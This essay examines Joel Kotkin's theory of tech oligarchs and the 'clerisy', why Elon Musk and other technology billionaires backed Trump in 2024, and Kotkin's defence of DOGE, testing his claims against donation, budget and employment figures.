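# Joel Kotkin on the tech right, Elon Musk and the political realignment of 2024–25

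## Kotkin's theory of oligarchs and the clerisy before 2024

Joel Kotkin is an American writer on cities, demography and class. *About Joel*, a page on his website, lists him as a fellow in urban futures at Chapman University in Orange, California, and a senior research fellow at the Civitas Institute of the University of Texas at Austin. He writes regular columns for the British online magazine spiked and Canada's National Post, and his biography on Newsletterly, a newsletter directory, also lists UnHerd, the Los Angeles Times, National Review and The Telegraph. Most of these outlets lean right, but Kotkin's own politics are hard to place. Robinson (2025), in *Joel Kotkin Guests at Unbridled, A Civitas Institute Series*, called him "equal parts old-time liberal and contemporary conservative". Kotkin (2022), in *The Looming Extinction of the Working Class*, an essay for the conservative Claremont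 Institute, wrote that he was not a conservative. Kotkin (2022), in *Red Dusk*, remarked that the writer David Goldman might have voted for Donald Trump twice but that he himself had not. He most likely meant that he had never voted for Trump, though the remark could also mean that he had done so only once.

Since at least 2014, Kotkin has argued that the United States and other rich democracies are sliding into what he calls neo-feudalism, in which wealth gathers in few hands, people seldom rise above the class they were born into, and the class of small owners shrinks. The beneficiaries, in his account, are the very rich (his "oligarchs") and the educated professionals who shape opinion and write rules (his "clerisy"). He described the two groups as allies of each other and of the Democratic Party. In 2024, however, Elon Musk and several other technology billionaires backed Trump.

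### The classes

Kotkin set out his theory of oligarchs and the clerisy in two books, *The New Class Conflict* (2014) and *The Coming of Neo-Feudalism* (2020). The estate names he uses come from pre-revolutionary France, where the clergy formed the First Estate, the nobility the Second, and everyone else the Third.

The oligarchs take the place of the nobility. In *America's Drift toward Feudalism*, a 2019 essay in American Affairs, Kotkin identified the most powerful of them as the heads of six firms: Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Netflix. As Marriott (2025) summarises the analogy in *Tech Bros Threaten to Make Serfs of Us All*, technology firms control the digital territory on which other people sell goods, take delivery jobs or post videos, much as medieval lords controlled land. In Kotkin's account, the oligarchs want above all to keep that territory. He thought them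 more dangerous than past industrialists for an economic reason, which Samson (2014) outlines in *Joel Kotkin*, a study guide to the first book. A carmaker needed a large workforce and customers with money to spend, so its owners had to care to some degree whether ordinary people prospered. A company that sells advertising or entertainment online employs few people and can grow rich without widespread prosperity.

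The poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge coined the word "clerisy" around 1830. Kotkin uses it for academics, journalists, teachers, lawyers, consultants, civil servants and, increasingly, salaried doctors. They hold power through teaching, persuasion and regulation, and they want a society in which credentialed experts make the decisions. Kotkin cites two estimates of their number without choosing between them. The writer Michael Lind puts it at 15 per cent of the American workforce, and the political scientist Charles Murray at about 2.4 million people, roughly a tenth as many. The gap matters for a theory about who rules, because the larger estimate includes schoolteachers, while the smaller includes only senior people in law, government, universities and the media.

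Kotkin divides the Third Estate into a property-owning middle class and a working class that is coming to resemble medieval serfs, with little chance of owning much or of improving its lot without government transfers, according to passages from his 2020 book quoted in the economist Arnold Kling's review for Econlib. The owners, whom Kotkin often calls the yeomanry, are small business people, skilled workers and homeowners. The serfs include gig drivers, warehouse staff and renters who will never buy. He believes both groups want roughly what the post-war generation got: a house, steady private work, affordable energy and better prospects for their children. His best evidence that they are losing this is the decline in home ownership among Americans aged 25 to 34, which he reports fell from 45.4 per cent in 2000 to 37 per cent in 2016.

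Kotkin's argument about incomes is weaker. He often cites the finding that about 90 per cent of Americans born in 1940 earned more than their parents, against half of those born in the 1980s. *The New Road to Serfdom*, a review in Law & Liberty, counters that it was easy to out-earn fathers who had worked through the Great Depression. It also cites the economist Michael Strain's figures that the median wage rose 24 per cent after 1990 and that 79 per cent of sons raised in the poorest fifth out-earned their fathers. Kling complains that Kotkin ignores this literature and that many of his footnotes cite journalists' rhetoric rather than research. These objections considerably weaken the claim that most people are getting poorer, but they do less to weaken the claim that ownership and influence are concentrating, which is the one that matters for the events of 2024.

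### Why the two elites needed each other

A few hundred very rich people have too few votes to protect their position, which lasts only if enough others accept it. Kotkin therefore argued that the oligarchs need allies in government, the media and the universities. They use their wealth to gain these allies by financing non-profits and university centres, employing people in the culture industries, and sometimes buying an institution outright, as Jeff Bezos of Amazon did with the Washington Post.

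In return, the clerisy justifies the oligarchs' power. In *Our Neo-Feudal Future*, Kotkin (2021) compared its members to the medieval clergy, whose doctrines supplemented the landowners' military power. He wrote that journalists, entertainers and teachers now produce the stories and arguments that support a common outlook, and that they police people who dissent from it.

Kotkin thought this took little plotting. The two groups attend the same universities, live in the same districts, and believe they rose on merit. Managers with good degrees find government by experts attractive because the experts resemble them.

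Kotkin's most frequent example is climate policy. Strict rules raise the cost of energy, which an oil rigger or a builder with an old truck feels at once. A software billionaire hardly notices, and may profit from subsidised investments in renewable power. The rules also create work for the officials, lawyers and consultants who administer them. Both elites can therefore sincerely favour the policy and still gain by it. Kotkin is inconsistent about the clerisy's intent. In the 2022 essay he writes that it destroys the middle class "intentionally for ideological reasons", but a few paragraphs later, on climate policy, he writes that it would be an exaggeration to speak of intent.

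Kotkin expected the alliance of oligarchs and clerisy to favour the Democrats, each group for its own reasons. Much of the clerisy works for the state or makes its living from regulation, and Democrats wanted a bigger state and more regulation. The oligarchs shared the party's views on immigration, gender and the environment. They cared most about being free to buy up their competitors, and had little to fear from the party on this because, as Kotkin points out, the Clinton and Obama administrations had let the big technology firms do so.

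Political donations mostly fitted Kotkin's theory. The technology journalist Greg Ferenstein, writing in City Journal's *The Disrupters*, reports that 83 per cent of donations from the top internet firms in 2008 went to Barack Obama over John McCain. Among start-up founders and investors, though, the share going to liberal-leaning causes was 63 per cent. The rich outside technology had never aligned with the Democrats, and Kotkin himself observed in 2022 that manufacturers and agribusiness favoured Republicans by three to one. Fred Siegel's foreword to *The New Class Conflict* (2014) had already described two ruling classes, one producing digital and financial abstractions and the other making material things. A reviewer of the book for *Reason* noted that Kotkin treated neither the oligarchs nor the clerisy as a monolith.

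By December 2021 Kotkin had dropped most of this caution. He wrote that past American elites had fought over slavery, labour and war, but that today's were "unified in their progressive outlook on all things social and cultural". Events over the next three years contradicted this claim more than any other he made before 2024.

### Oligarchical socialism

In *America is Moving Toward an Oligarchical Socialism*, a column for the Orange County Register, Kotkin (2018) also predicted what kind of society the alliance would build. A few technology and finance magnates would keep their wealth, and the state would provide everyone else with cash, housing subsidies and health care.

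In Kotkin's account, software firms need few workers, so a growing share of the population will live on casual "gig" work. People with no prospects may turn on the rich, and a guaranteed income of $500 or $1,000 a month makes that less likely. It also helps employers, because public benefits take the place of the health insurance and pensions that old industrial companies often paid for and gig companies do not. The recipients get by, but they rent small flats and never build up property. The plan is socialist in its welfare spending but leaves ownership unchanged.

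Kotkin expected the middle class, rather than the oligarchs, to pay the bill. Drawing on the political scientist Jeffrey Winters, he argued that the very rich care less about tax rates than about protecting their capital and market share, partly because they are so good at avoiding tax. In a television interview that his website records in *Tucker Carlson Highlights 'Terrifying' Prediction*, he said the upper middle class would be the target, because "that's where the money is".

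Kotkin relies heavily on Ferenstein for evidence of what the oligarchs believe. He cites the same 147 founders, whom he says Ferenstein interviewed, in 2018, in 2019 and in spiked's *Gavin Newsom's American dystopia* (2025). According to Kotkin, most of them expected a small group of talented people to generate an ever larger share of wealth while the rest lived on gig work and government aid.

Ferenstein's own account differs in several places. He emailed thousands of founders picked at random from the start-up database Crunchbase, and 147 ended up in the sample. He conducted the interviews separately, with a handful of well-known figures. He calls the prediction about gig work and aid "the most common answer", which need not mean a majority. He added his questions about inequality late, so only 12 to 14 people answered them. About eight of 12 thought that in a perfect meritocracy the top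 tenth would receive at least half of all income.

More importantly, many of Ferenstein's founders were optimists who expected the new economy to bring most people prosperity and leisure, and they wanted everyone to have a chance to start a company. Kotkin reports these views as indifference to mobility. The founders also disagreed with him about who should pay for a basic income. Sam Altman, then president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, told Ferenstein that taxes on the most successful should fund it. Kotkin may be right that billionaires would avoid such a tax, but that is his forecast, not something the founders said. The founder of a young start-up is also not an oligarch in Kotkin's sense, and very few of the 147 founders can have had anything like the wealth of Bezos or Mark Zuckerberg.

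A larger study supports part of Kotkin's account. In February 2017 Ferenstein and the political scientists David Broockman and Neil Malhotra surveyed technology founders, political donors and the general public. Crooked Timber's *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* (2023) explains that they wanted to know whether the founders would try to change the Democratic Party from within or leave it. According to the researchers' summary for Good Authority, the founders held liberal views on redistribution and conservative views on regulation, a combination the researchers did not find among party elites or the public. So Kotkin was right that rich technology founders could accept a generous welfare state. But the researchers also expected the founders to clash with the Democrats over regulation, while in Kotkin's 2018 account the socialists' demands hardly threatened the oligarchs.

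### Musk before 2024

In the 2018 column Kotkin listed Musk, Zuckerberg, Altman and eBay founder Pierre Omidyar as oligarchs who favoured a guaranteed wage. He also wrote that public subsidies would have to support people such as the "erratically paid" workers at Tesla's car factory. In a 2019 Quillette essay, *What Do the Oligarchs Have in Mind for Us?*, he repeated the charge about the guaranteed wage. In a 2022 Hoover Institution interview he cited a man who knew both Zuckerberg and Musk as saying that Zuckerberg wanted people to lose themselves in the metaverse and Musk wanted to take them off the planet.

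That same year he began to describe Musk differently. In an UnHerd column on what he called a capitalist civil war, written just after Musk agreed to buy Twitter, Kotkin (2022) argued that Musk was primarily an industrialist. Because Musk builds cars and rockets, he needs cheap energy and worries about regulation, which set him against California's legislature in a way that did not apply to Google or Meta. This was an early form of the contrast between makers and software firms that Kotkin later used to explain the realignment of 2024. Yet he never withdrew the older charge. His spiked column of October 2025, written after Musk had spent months cutting the federal government, still lists Musk as a supporter of a guaranteed income.

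Kotkin had foreseen that the two elites might split, but mostly over a different issue. In 2019 he suggested that as younger Americans moved left, the clerisy and the oligarchs could fight over who would pay for the welfare state. In the 2022 column he expected a fight among capitalists but thought it unlikely that much of Silicon Valley would take refuge with the Republicans.

### The tech right and the break of 2024

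The phrase "tech right" seems to date from 2023, when the political commentator Richard Hanania used it in a newsletter post, as RealClearBooks' *The First Tech Right* notes. In *Understanding the Tech Right*, Hanania applied it to Musk, the investors Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, and others who accepted inequality, as conservatives do, but welcomed technological change. He added that most technology entrepreneurs were not conservatives.

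Musk endorsed Trump on 13 July 2024, the day a gunman wounded Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania. By late October, *The Catturd to Silicon Valley Billionaire Pipeline Must Be Broken* (Hanania, 2024) described Musk and a group of technology chief executives as "all in on Trump". Trump won the election on 5 November and a week later chose Musk to help lead the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a drive to cut federal spending and staff. Logos' *The Path to Oligarchic Governance* recounts that Musk, Zuckerberg, Bezos, Sundar Pichai of Google and Tim Cook of Apple appeared near Trump at the inauguration on 20 January 2025. Musk left the government at the end of May 2025.

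On Kotkin's theory, the effect of some oligarchs turning against the clerisy depends on how much they needed it. If great fortunes were acceptable because universities, newspapers and officials approved of them, then billionaires who attack those institutions put their own position at risk, and people outside both elites may gain some freedom to act. But a man who owns a social network and holds government contracts may not need the clerisy's approval, in which case he can change parties and keep all his power.

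## Why some technology billionaires backed Trump, in Kotkin's account

Kotkin gave two explanations for why technology billionaires backed Trump in 2024. One is that taxes and regulation under President Joe Biden pushed founders and investors into politics. The other is that the very rich divide politically according to how they make their money. Musk and the new defence firms need cheap energy, land and factory labour, so environmental and labour laws cost them a lot, while Google, Meta and Microsoft can easily tolerate such laws. Kotkin usually did not separate the two explanations. Biden's policies might explain why some billionaires switched to Trump in 2024, but because those policies applied to everyone, Kotkin needs the difference between industries to explain why others did not.

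### Regulation and taxes under Biden

Technology founders long thought politics beneath them. In *The Battle of the Oligarchs*, a January 2025 column for The Spectator, Kotkin adopted the historian Tevi Troy's idea that increasing regulation forced them to become major donors. He wrote that Musk saw big government as a barrier to his ambitions, and that the investors Marc Andreessen, David Sacks and Chamath Palihapitiya agreed.

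Kotkin lists the billionaires' grievances in *Elon Musk and the Rise of the Alt-Oligarchy* (December 2024). He wrote that Biden had tried to undermine fossil fuels, promote racial quotas, censor the internet and raise taxes, particularly on capital gains, and he thought the taxes upset many rich people most. Founders and investors make most of their money when their shares rise in value, so a capital gains tax affects them more than a tax on salaries does. Congress never passed the increase Biden proposed, so only the prospect of it could have swayed anyone.

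Kotkin also thought that business feared what Kamala Harris, who replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate, would do. In *Elon Musk and Woke Capital are in a Battle for the Future* (2024), an October column for the Telegraph, he wrote that producers expected her to extend California's environmental and labour laws to the whole country. As an example of what to expect, he cited California's coastal commission, which was looking into blocking rocket launches from Vandenberg, a military base on the coast, apparently to punish Musk for supporting Trump. The example is awkward because the commission is a state body and, by Kotkin's account, the dispute resulted from Musk's support for Trump, so it cannot have caused that support.

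The regulation explanation fits the timing fairly well, since Kotkin reported that the financial industries overwhelmingly favoured Biden in 2020 but leaned slightly Republican by October 2024. It fits Google much less well. The Biden administration was fighting the company in court over its market power, so Google had as good a reason as anyone to want a new government. Yet Kotkin noted that one of Google's top lawyers in that case had reportedly coached Harris for her debate with Trump.

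### Makers and software firms

In the same October column, Kotkin compared the election to a war between the daimyo, the feudal lords of sixteenth-century Japan. He put the "producer economy", the industries that make, move or extract physical things, on Trump's side, and the "ephemeral" economy of software, media and entertainment on Harris's. He was less consistent about finance. In October he said it leaned towards Trump, but in December he listed Wall Street as part of the ephemeral economy that supported the Democrats.

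Kotkin's argument starts from costs, as did his 2022 column about Musk. A manufacturer needs flexible labour laws and room to expand as well as affordable energy, and Kotkin listed these among the reasons Musk pulled out of California despite its skilled workforce. A company that sells software or streams films manufactures little in the United States, so its owners can support, or at least tolerate, strict environmental and labour laws. Trade divides the two sides similarly, because Trump's tariffs threatened firms that had moved production abroad.

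Kotkin counted the new defence companies as producers. The best known are Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces and intelligence agencies, and Anduril, Palmer Luckey's maker of drones and other weapons. Kotkin expected Trump to spend more on defence and space, which gave these companies an obvious reason to like him, and they hoped to take business from older contractors such as Boeing. By May 2025 Kotkin had added a geographical reason. Military and space equipment must be built in the United States for security reasons, he wrote in *Donald Trump has scrambled the old class allegiances*, so the firms need factory space, skilled workers and reasonably priced housing. One executive told him they also need "good places to blow things up", which Texas has.

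In the December column, Kotkin also called the pro-Trump billionaires an "alt-oligarchy" and their movement "the revolt of capitalist outlaws", meaning that they came from outside the corporate elite. His examples included Scott Bessent, Trump's choice for treasury secretary, who ran a smallish hedge fund and had not come from Goldman Sachs, and Warren Stephens, whom he called a second-tier financier. Neither man is a manufacturer, so the idea does not depend on what a business makes. Kotkin placed General Motors, which is a manufacturer, with the Democrats, because established carmakers want subsidies and protection from foreign competitors.

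Kotkin made a related point in *Trump is Dividing America's Oligarchs* (2024), published in July, a week after Musk endorsed Trump. He wrote that Trump's donors tended to be investors who controlled their own funds and answered less to shareholders or a board, while the heads of big corporations favoured the Democrats. He did not say how this fitted with the division between producers and software firms.

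### The same division among voters

In May 2025 Kotkin extended the argument from billionaires to everyone else. Within the middle class, he contrasted professionals with small-business owners. The professionals largely belong to what he calls the clerisy, which has a stake in government and regulation. He asked where a new environmental engineer or diversity consultant would find a job if Trump abolished green and race-conscious policies. Small-business owners pay for the same rules and the taxes that go with them.

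Kotkin divided the working class by industry. People in what he called the "carbon economy" of fossil fuels, manufacturing, farming and logistics tend to vote for the right, partly because climate rules raise their costs and may send their jobs abroad. In his view, restaurant workers, nurses and people on welfare have plenty of reasons to want a bigger government. Trump won about half of voters with incomes under $50,000, which Kotkin took as a sign of how divided the group was.

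That figure shows a split but not its cause. Kotkin gave no breakdown of votes by occupation, and other differences could produce the same pattern. Oil rigs and building sites employ mostly men, for instance, while most nurses are women, and American men vote Republican more often than women do. The theory does at least lead to a prediction that could go against Trump. Kotkin noted that many small businesses sell imported goods, notably from China, and that tariffs might push their owners back towards the Democrats.

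He also applied the idea of dependence on government unevenly. He treated income from the state as a reason for voters to choose Democrats, but expected Palantir, Anduril and SpaceX to favour Trump because they also earn a great deal from the state. The difference seems to depend on which part of the government pays, which is a narrower claim than the one about makers and software firms.

### Hard cases

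Several of the best-known members of the tech right made their fortunes in the ephemeral economy. Andreessen co-founded Netscape, an early web browser company, and then a venture capital firm. Thiel and Sacks became rich through the online payments company PayPal, and Thiel was also an early investor in Facebook. Kotkin dealt with this by classifying Thiel and his fellow investor Joe Lonsdale by Palantir, which they co-founded. But Palantir mostly sells software, which takes no more land or factory labour to write than Google's does. Andreessen and Sacks fit the theory even less well, and Kotkin explained their support for Trump by pointing to regulation.

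Some companies on the Democratic side don't fit the pattern either. Kotkin put e-commerce among the businesses with few blue-collar workers, but Amazon runs warehouses and delivery vans and employs a very large manual workforce. He also described Boeing, which builds aircraft, as leaning Democratic. Together with General Motors, these cases suggest that a company's age and standing mattered at least as much as what it produced. The July distinction between people who control their own money and people who answer to a board explains more of the list, including Andreessen, Sacks, Thiel and the hedge-fund managers. It fits Musk less well, because Tesla has outside shareholders and a board.

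Musk is Kotkin's central example of a producer, but he also bought Twitter, now X, which is as ephemeral a business as any. His position on electric cars is a bigger problem for Kotkin's theory that billionaires follow the needs of their businesses. Trump opposed the rules that pushed carmakers towards electric vehicles, and Musk, the largest American producer of them, seemed to agree with him. Kotkin mentioned this irony in brackets, but it deserved more attention. Perhaps Musk thought Tesla could survive without the rules better than its weaker rivals could, or perhaps he cared more about SpaceX. Kotkin hinted at the second possibility when he wrote that a Trump presidency made the solar system Musk's oyster, but he never argued for it.

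### The SpaceX share sale

Kotkin wrote about Musk as an industrialist again in an UnHerd essay of 25 May 2026, shortly before SpaceX was due to sell shares to the public. Reports suggested that the sale could raise $80 billion, compared with the $26 billion the oil company Saudi Aramco raised in 2019. Kotkin saw the sale as a sign that investors were turning from "purely digital platforms" to physical industry. He wrote that Google, Meta and Amazon had grown rich by improving the internet, while the space companies would expand what people can make and where they can make it. He pointed to drug development in orbit and to forecasts that the space industry's annual revenue would grow from about $600 billion to $1.8 trillion by 2035.

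In the essay, Kotkin discussed artificial intelligence only as something SpaceX might house, suggesting that companies could build data centres in space to avoid the growing opposition to them in rural America. He did not mention that SpaceX already had its own AI business. It had merged in February 2026 with Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and had absorbed the social network X the year before. Kotkin presented SpaceX as a move away from digital platforms, although it owned both X and Grok.

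An investor who bought SpaceX shares was buying rockets, satellites, a social network and an AI developer together, and Kotkin did not estimate how much of the valuation came from each. If much of it came from AI, investors were betting partly on software, and the share sale would be poor evidence that they had come to prefer industry.

AI also blurs the division, because Google, Meta and Microsoft now need the things that Kotkin said set Musk apart from them. Training and running large models takes data centres, which need land, construction workers and a great deal of electricity. Kotkin's distinction described these companies better in 2014 than in 2024, and it may weaken further.

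### Who paid for the 2024 campaign

Kotkin insisted throughout that most oligarchs still supported the Democrats, and he used campaign money as evidence. His figures are only roughly right. In December 2024 he put Musk's spending for Trump at an estimated $239 million, but later filings raised the total. *Elon Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election*, by the CNN reporters Wright and Leeds-Matthews, bases its figure on the year-end reports. *Elon Musk Tops List of 2024 Political Donors*, by Meyers, cites a total of $291 million from the campaign-finance group OpenSecrets. These totals cover all of Musk's spending for Republicans, though most of it went to help Trump.

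Kotkin's figure for Harris was less accurate. He wrote that billionaires such as Bill Gates and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman had helped her raise "well over $1.5 billion". The Federal Election Commission (2025) recorded receipts of $1.175 billion for her campaign committee, including what it had raised for Biden before he withdrew in July. Trump's committee took in $475 million. Bloomberg's *Harris Campaign, Democratic Party Ended Election With No Debt* (2024) put the combined spending of the Harris campaign and the Democratic National Committee at close to $1.5 billion. Kotkin's figure is therefore too high for the campaign alone and slightly too high even with the party added, though including outside groups that supported her could bring the total up to it. His October statement that she had raised over $1 billion, two to three times as much as Trump, was accurate.

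These totals are a poor guide to how billionaires gave, because the law limits what one person can give a candidate. The very rich give mainly to super PACs, outside groups that can accept unlimited sums. *Billionaires Buying Elections* (2025), a report by Americans for Tax Fairness, which campaigns for higher taxes on the rich, found that the 100 billionaire families that gave most spent $2.6 billion on the 2024 federal elections. Republican causes received 70 per cent of this and Democratic ones 23 per cent. Excluding Musk's $278 million, by the group's count, the other families still gave Republicans more than two and a half times what they gave Democrats.

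Some Democratic money is harder to see. George Soros was not on OpenSecrets' list of the top 100 donors, but Meyers notes that a non-profit Soros funds gave $60 million to a super PAC. Even if the tax group missed both that sum and the $50 million that Kotkin says Gates gave, Republicans would still lead by more than $1 billion.

Kotkin has a better case if one counts donors. *Trump's bargain with the oligarchs*, an essay reposted on a web forum, cites a Forbes count from the eve of the election that found 83 billionaires had given to Harris and 52 to Trump. But Trump's billionaire backers gave far more, and for an argument about how wealth buys political power, the amount surely matters more than the number of donors.

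The list of top donors also fits poorly with the idea that the producers were on one side. The seven largest all supported Republicans. Musk gave the most, and the shipping-supplies owners Richard and Elizabeth Uihlein might count as producers too. But Timothy Mellon is a banking heir, and Kenneth Griffin, Jeffrey Yass and Paul Singer run hedge funds or trading firms. Several of these donors had supported Republicans for years, so their donations reveal little about what changed in 2024. The donations do show that much of the money behind Trump's party came from finance, which Kotkin counts as ephemeral.

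### Rival explanations

One alternative keeps Kotkin's emphasis on regulation but narrows it to competition law. Venture capitalists often profit when a large company buys a start-up they have funded, so strict enforcement threatens their income. Biden's Federal Trade Commission, under Lina Khan, enforced the law strictly. Kotkin mentioned Khan only to point out that Harris supporters such as the investor Mark Cuban wanted her gone, but the same complaint could lead another investor to Trump.

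Cryptocurrency was a second specific grievance. According to Meyers, Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave mainly to a pro-crypto group that supported and opposed candidates of both parties, which looks more like single-issue lobbying than a conversion to the right. Trump later made Sacks his crypto tsar. Kotkin did not discuss crypto when he explained in his January column why such investors had turned to Trump, and this is probably the largest gap in his account of them. Antitrust and crypto policy explain the investors' support for Trump better than factories and land do, but they explain Musk's less well because his main businesses were cars and rockets.

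Noah (2026), in *How the Tech World Turned Evil*, takes a harsher view of the same motive, describing the industry's leaders as greedy monopolists who would sooner destroy democracy than let government restrain them. That description does not explain why only some of them backed Trump in 2024, since Kotkin saw just as much appetite for monopoly among Harris's donors.

Other writers date the change earlier. *Thinking About the 'Tech Fascists' and What to Do About Them* (Barrett, 2026) cites a 2009 essay in which Thiel wrote that freedom and democracy were incompatible. Thiel also supported Trump in 2016. Biden's taxes cannot explain either. The historian Quinn Slobodian told The Signal (2025) that 2020 was the breaking point for Trump's billionaire supporters, particularly Musk, who announced in December 2020, before Biden took office, that he had moved to Texas. Kotkin's account can accommodate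 some of this, because he wrote that Biden's failures had accelerated the shift, which could have begun earlier. A long drift explains Thiel much better than Kotkin's account does, but it does less to explain why Musk waited until 2024 to spend hundreds of millions of dollars.

The remaining explanation is that some owners had come to resent their employees' politics, and Kotkin supplied much of the evidence for it. In July 2024 he reported that Amazon's employees had given 77 per cent of their 2020 donations to Biden, and Google's 88 per cent. In *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future*, an October 2026 column for *spiked*, he wrote that almost all the donations from employees of Meta, Google and Amazon that year had gone to Democrats, and that staff at leading AI firms had given Democrats nearly ten times what they gave Republicans. He quoted Jim Wunderman, a former head of the Bay Area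 Council, a business association, who said that chief executives go along with this because they "fear their employees".

If Wunderman is right, Kotkin's figures are weak evidence about the oligarchs. They record the views of engineers and managers, who belong in Kotkin's professional class, and the owners may have been keeping quiet. Investors like Andreessen and Sacks employ few people and could say what they liked. Musk had a large workforce, but Twitter had kept running after he bought it and cut most of its staff. Wunderman's explanation accounts for who felt free to support Trump in 2024, including people whom the producer theory misses. But it rests on one remark, and it doesn't explain why an owner would want to support Trump.

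## Kotkin's case for DOGE as a fight against the clerisy

Kotkin defended DOGE in *DOGE is waging a class war on America's new clerisy*, a column published in *spiked* on 27 February 2025, five weeks after Trump's inauguration. He argued that the outcry against DOGE came largely from people who lived off federal money. Most critics described a billionaire attacking civil servants, but Kotkin saw the real conflict as one within the middle class, between those who work for the state and those who pay for it. He also set conditions for DOGE's success, and over the following months DOGE failed to meet most of them.

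### The argument

Kotkin starts from the claim that government employees and government-funded non-profits are a class with its own interests. He described a large protected group of people who want to keep their livelihoods, many of whom, he wrote, have few other chances of decent pay. He rejected the idea of a "deep state", which he left to "right-wing paranoids". He blamed the group's growing power mainly on Congress, which avoids hard debates and lets agencies impose unpopular rules, such as those favouring electric cars.

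Kotkin also linked this class to the Democratic Party. Citing a Berkeley study, he reported that the share of federal workers who identified as Republicans fell from a third in 1997 to a quarter in 2019, and that twice as many identified as Democrats. He added that federal employees gave Kamala Harris about 84 per cent of their donations in 2024. The party identification figures are a better guide to the workforce's politics, since only a minority of employees donate and they are probably the most partisan. If a quarter are Republicans and about half are Democrats, the remaining quarter are neither, so the workforce is much more politically mixed than its donations.

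Kotkin's next premise is that small-business owners and manual workers bear the cost, because they pay the taxes and follow the rules. He wrote that public workers' pay and pensions are well above those in the private sector, and that government workers in California earn roughly twice the average private wage. The pay comparison is weak because, as Kotkin himself noted, government jobs are now mainly white-collar and go to people with degrees. Comparing their average pay with that of a workforce that includes shop assistants and farm workers tells us little about whether the state overpays.

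He concluded from these premises that DOGE was on the side of the people who pay. This conclusion needs more support than he gave it, because cutting an agency's staff does not repeal its rules, and a builder who needs a permit may wait longer for it. DOGE would have helped small businesses most by removing regulations, which was one of its stated aims. *A Dirge for DOGE* (2025), from the libertarian magazine Reason, lists that aim among the goals DOGE mostly failed to meet.

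Kotkin dealt with Musk's private interests in one sentence. He thought Tesla was as likely to lose from the end of electric-vehicle mandates as Musk was to gain from DOGE. But the mandates were a separate policy, and a loss at Tesla would not rule out gains elsewhere. Musk wanted to abolish the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees consumer payments, a business X was preparing to enter.

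### Djilas and the Third Estate

Kotkin borrowed the phrase "new class" from Milovan Djilas, a Yugoslav communist leader who turned against his party and published a book of that name in 1957. Marxists had expected classes to disappear along with private property. Djilas argued that party officials had become a class themselves, because they controlled the nationalised factories and land and took privileges from them much as owners would. Kotkin took from this the idea that people can belong to a class because of the office they hold, even if they own nothing. The comparison is loose, because Djilas's officials ran a whole economy and allowed no opposition, whereas American civil servants answer to politicians who can cut their budgets and did so in 2025.

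Kotkin again drew a comparison with France before the revolution, where bishops were powerful but parish priests often lived no better than their parishioners. He likened DOGE to the events of June 1789, when deputies of the Third Estate, locked out of their meeting hall, met on an indoor tennis court and swore not to separate until France had a constitution.

Those deputies were an elected assembly defying the head of state, whereas DOGE was created by the head of state's executive order and cancelled spending that Congress had approved. Kotkin could answer that Trump had just won an election and the officials had not. Even so, if a weak Congress caused the problem, moving power from the agencies to the president does not solve it. The point about priests is stronger. Many of them sided with the Third Estate that June, which suggests that a campaign against the clerisy should try to win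 over its lower ranks.

### Kotkin's conditions

Kotkin came close to that advice. He wrote that government workers should not automatically be treated as villains, and that DOGE should leave alone the people who staff post offices and military bases. He thought the trouble was at the higher levels, and in the ties between the state and its favoured businesses, non-profits and universities. DOGE should therefore look more at what government costs and how much power officials have than at how many officials there are.

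He also warned against mass staff cuts, saying most Americans would find them cruel or fear their effect on the economy. He preferred pruning wasteful programmes to closing whole departments. He argued that Musk needed to find common ground with Democrats, some of whom had supported Bill Clinton's "reinventing government" programme in the 1990s. He also said the work had to be a real search for efficiency rather than "an exercise in Trumpian revenge".

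### The figures on spending and jobs

Kotkin wrote that Biden's budget for 2025 put total spending more than 60 per cent above its 2019 level. That is correct before adjusting for inflation. The federal government spent about $4.45 trillion in fiscal 2019, and Biden asked for about $7.27 trillion for fiscal 2025, which is 63 per cent more. Consumer prices rose by about 26 per cent between those years, so the increase after inflation was about 30 per cent.

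The budget was also only a request, although Kotkin wrote that Biden had "signed" it. Actual spending in fiscal 2025 was fairly close to the request, at $7.01 trillion, according to Treasury data cited by The Daily Beast (2025). That is still a large real increase over six years, but much of it went on pensions, health care and interest on the debt, so it is poor evidence that the bureaucracy had grown nearly as much.

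Kotkin's other main figure, that government at all levels added 1.5 million workers in Biden's first three years, is about right. The official figures add up to roughly 1.43 million, using for 2022 the average of 23,000 jobs a month quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Government Employees Exceed 23 Million For the First Time*. Few of those jobs were federal: Bureau of Labor Statistics data show that federal employment rose by about 91,000 between January 2021 and January 2024, about 6 per cent of Kotkin's total.

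Most of the rest were in state and local government, above all in education. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Chart 16. Over-the-year employment change in government, by component industry* shows that public schools, colleges and universities added 495,000 jobs in 2021, while the rest of government lost 47,000. Many of these institutions were refilling posts they had cut during the pandemic. Kotkin counts teachers in the clerisy, so he could fairly say that the clerisy had grown. But Musk had no authority over state and local governments, so almost all of the growth that Kotkin used to justify DOGE was beyond its reach.

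### What DOGE cut

Musk and the entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy, who left the project before it began work, had proposed cutting federal spending by $2 trillion and the workforce by 75 per cent, according to Michigan Public (2025). The job cuts would have contributed little to the spending target. Chris Edwards of the libertarian Cato Institute estimated that the loss of 256,000 federal jobs in 2025 saved about $41 billion a year, the news service The Center Square reported. At that rate, about $160,000 per job, dismissing all 2.27 million civilian employees of the main agencies would save about $363 billion, less than a fifth of the $2 trillion target.

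DOGE eventually claimed savings of $215 billion. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the claim in *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026), named after the web page where DOGE posted its results. The page itemised only $110 billion, almost all from cancelled contracts and grants. The auditors did not have enough information to check the method behind 96 per cent of the claimed savings on grants. They found that a claimed saving of $1.7 billion on a computer services contract for military hospitals did not exist, because the Defense Department had never cancelled or reduced the contract. Of the 264 office leases on the list, 108 were already headed for termination before DOGE existed. DOGE did not answer the auditors' questions.

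GAO did not calculate its own total, so the true saving is unknown. Ma (2025), in *Elon Musk once called DOGE ‘the chainsaw for bureaucracy’*, cites a Politico analysis that found DOGE had greatly exaggerated its figures by counting each contract's maximum possible cost. According to Reason, the only cuts that Congress wrote into law as a result of DOGE were a $9 billion package affecting foreign aid and public broadcasting.

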